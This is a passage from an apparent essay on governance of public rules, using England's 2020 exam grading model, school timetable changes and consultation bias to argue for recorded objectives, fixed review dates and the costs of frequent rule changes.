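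| What would reopen it | The model lowers more than 20% of teachers' grades |

Designers are most likely to leave out the last two rows. If somebody had filled them in that spring, officials would have had to discuss who was likely to lose out months before results day. They would also have had a reason to reopen the limit in July, when they could see how many grades the model was going to lower. The record should also include objections, so that a later board doesn't mistake a narrow decision for a unanimous one.

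### The cost of changing the rules

Revising a rule takes up people's time even when the new rule is better. Suppose a new timetable saves a family two minutes a day over 180 school days, or six hours a year, but the family spends 12 hours rearranging childcare and work. It would take two years to recover that time. A district that revised its timetable every year would leave this family worse off each time, even though each timetable was better than the last.

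Frequent consultation also shifts influence towards people with more free time. If a district asks for views every term, a parent who works nights may answer once and then give up, while a retired campaigner answers every time. Using a short survey of a random sample, and paying people who join longer discussions, would reduce this bias but not remove it.

However, keeping an objective unchanged benefits some groups more than others, such as the richer neighbourhoods in Boston that kept their later elementary school start times. This is why the review date is fixed, so that nobody has to campaign for a review. Between reviews, the district can correct individual mistakes through appeals without changing the objective. When it changes a rule, it can give a year's notice or let current pupils keep the old one.

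England did not have time to do any of this in August 2020. Universities were using the first set of grades to make admissions decisions on the day they came out, so each day of delay in withdrawing those grades did more harm to the students the revision was meant to help.
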